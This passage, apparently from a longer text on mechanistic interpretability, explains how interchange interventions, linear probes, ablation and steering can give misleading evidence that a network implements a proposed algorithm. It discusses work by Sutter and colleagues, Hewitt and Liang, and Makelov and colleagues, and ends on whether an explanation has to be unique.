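Searching for neurons that match an algorithm is a form of *causal abstraction*. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables, finds activations that seem to correspond to each variable, and swaps those activations between runs. If the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

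Suppose the proposed algorithm adds up a total for each option and chooses the higher one. It chooses A on one menu, where A totals 12 and B totals 10, and again on a second, where A totals 7 and B totals 5. But if B's total from the first menu replaces its total in the second, the algorithm chooses B, because 10 is higher than 7. The researcher makes the same swap in the network, replacing the activations that supposedly hold B's total with those from the first menu, and checks whether the network's choice changes to B. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network makes the same choice as the algorithm.

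This test requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually limit it to linear maps, which amount to choosing directions in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

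- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The reason is that a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Every input leaves its own trace in the activations, so the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and select activations that lead to that answer.

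Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with Pythia, a family of small language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", after an introduction that mentioned Juana and Kristi. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible map, the swaps reached 100% accuracy even in untrained networks with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did.

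The proof resembles Anderson's. His function f turned one representation into another and changed the processes to compensate, and the map used by Sutter and colleagues does the same with the activations of a single network. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the sentence in the prompt changes only the weight on quality. A map that can detect the sentence could convert the same activations to 8 in one run and 4 in the other, making a smaller weight look like smaller values. A linear map can't do this, because it can't multiply the quality value by an amount that depends on the sentence.

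One partial safeguard is to test a map on new material, which can expose one that has only memorised its examples. A flexible map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it had not seen in training. The other safeguard is to use linear maps, but this assumes that the network stores the relevant quantities linearly, and other researchers have found exceptions. Even linear maps may learn part of the answer themselves, since they sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did.

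### Quantities that a network stores but doesn't use

Linear probes have similar problems. Suppose a network's activations contain both the quality and the price of an option, but its choices depend only on price. A probe can still recover quality perfectly, and if expensive products also tend to be better, the probe's output will predict the choices. The network may represent the quality score because it is useful for answering other questions, or because the network copied it from the prompt.

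A powerful probe can also learn to compute a quantity that the network never computed. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing for this by training a second probe of the same design on arbitrary labels. If the second probe learns those just as well, the first probe's success with the real labels is little evidence about the network. Researchers have suggested several other ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues, none of these resolved the debate.

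Removing a quantity from the activations tests whether the network needs it, but a negative result is ambiguous. For example, Gemma made nearly all the same choices after Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction, although steering along it had a large effect. The network might not normally use the direction, or it might hold the same information elsewhere. Removing every direction from which a probe can recover the preference would help distinguish these cases, but it might also remove other information.

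### States that no prompt produces

Interventions can mislead by putting a network in a state it would never reach on its own. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that swapping activations can switch on *dormant pathways*, connections that have no influence in ordinary runs.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and d. The first, a, is 1 when option A has high quality and −1 when it has low quality, but later layers don't use it. The second, d, is 0 for every ordinary prompt, but a higher d would raise A's logit. Quality therefore has no effect on the choice through this activation. A researcher might still study the sum a + d, which predicts quality perfectly on ordinary prompts because it equals a.

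To test the sum, the researcher changes it from −1 to 1 in a run where A has low quality. The usual method changes both numbers equally, so (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1). Because d is now 1, the model favours A. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses quality here, because the probe was accurate and the swap changed the choice. Swapping a and d separately would have revealed the mistake, since neither swap changes the choice. In a real network, though, the researcher doesn't know in advance which parts to separate.

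Steering carries a greater risk because the researcher can make the added vector any size. Researchers can compare the altered activations with those from many ordinary prompts to see whether the altered ones are outside the normal range. They can also test a random vector of the same size and steer in both directions. Walsh and Barkett's vector slightly raised the average bet whichever direction they steered, as a general disturbance might.

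### Whether an explanation has to be unique

In response to Makelov and colleagues, defenders of these methods argued that an explanation found by swapping activations is useful if it lets researchers predict and control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues think the disagreement is largely about what an explanation is for. They also point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions.

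Researchers who want a single explanation need a stricter standard than choosing the smallest circuit, because several circuits may be equally small, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify every component it leaves out. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several unrelated tests. A circuit that reproduces a decoy effect would be more convincing if it also predicted the network's choices with new products, a different order of options and a decoy further away.

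Whether a researcher needs to know which explanation is correct depends on the goal. A researcher who only wants to cancel the effect of the sentence about quality could double either the values or the weight, and the choices between A and B would return to a tie. But if the network uses the same quality values to answer other questions, doubling them when only the weight had changed would introduce errors into those answers. Because the two explanations predict the same choices but different answers to those other questions, a researcher should use the questions to test them.
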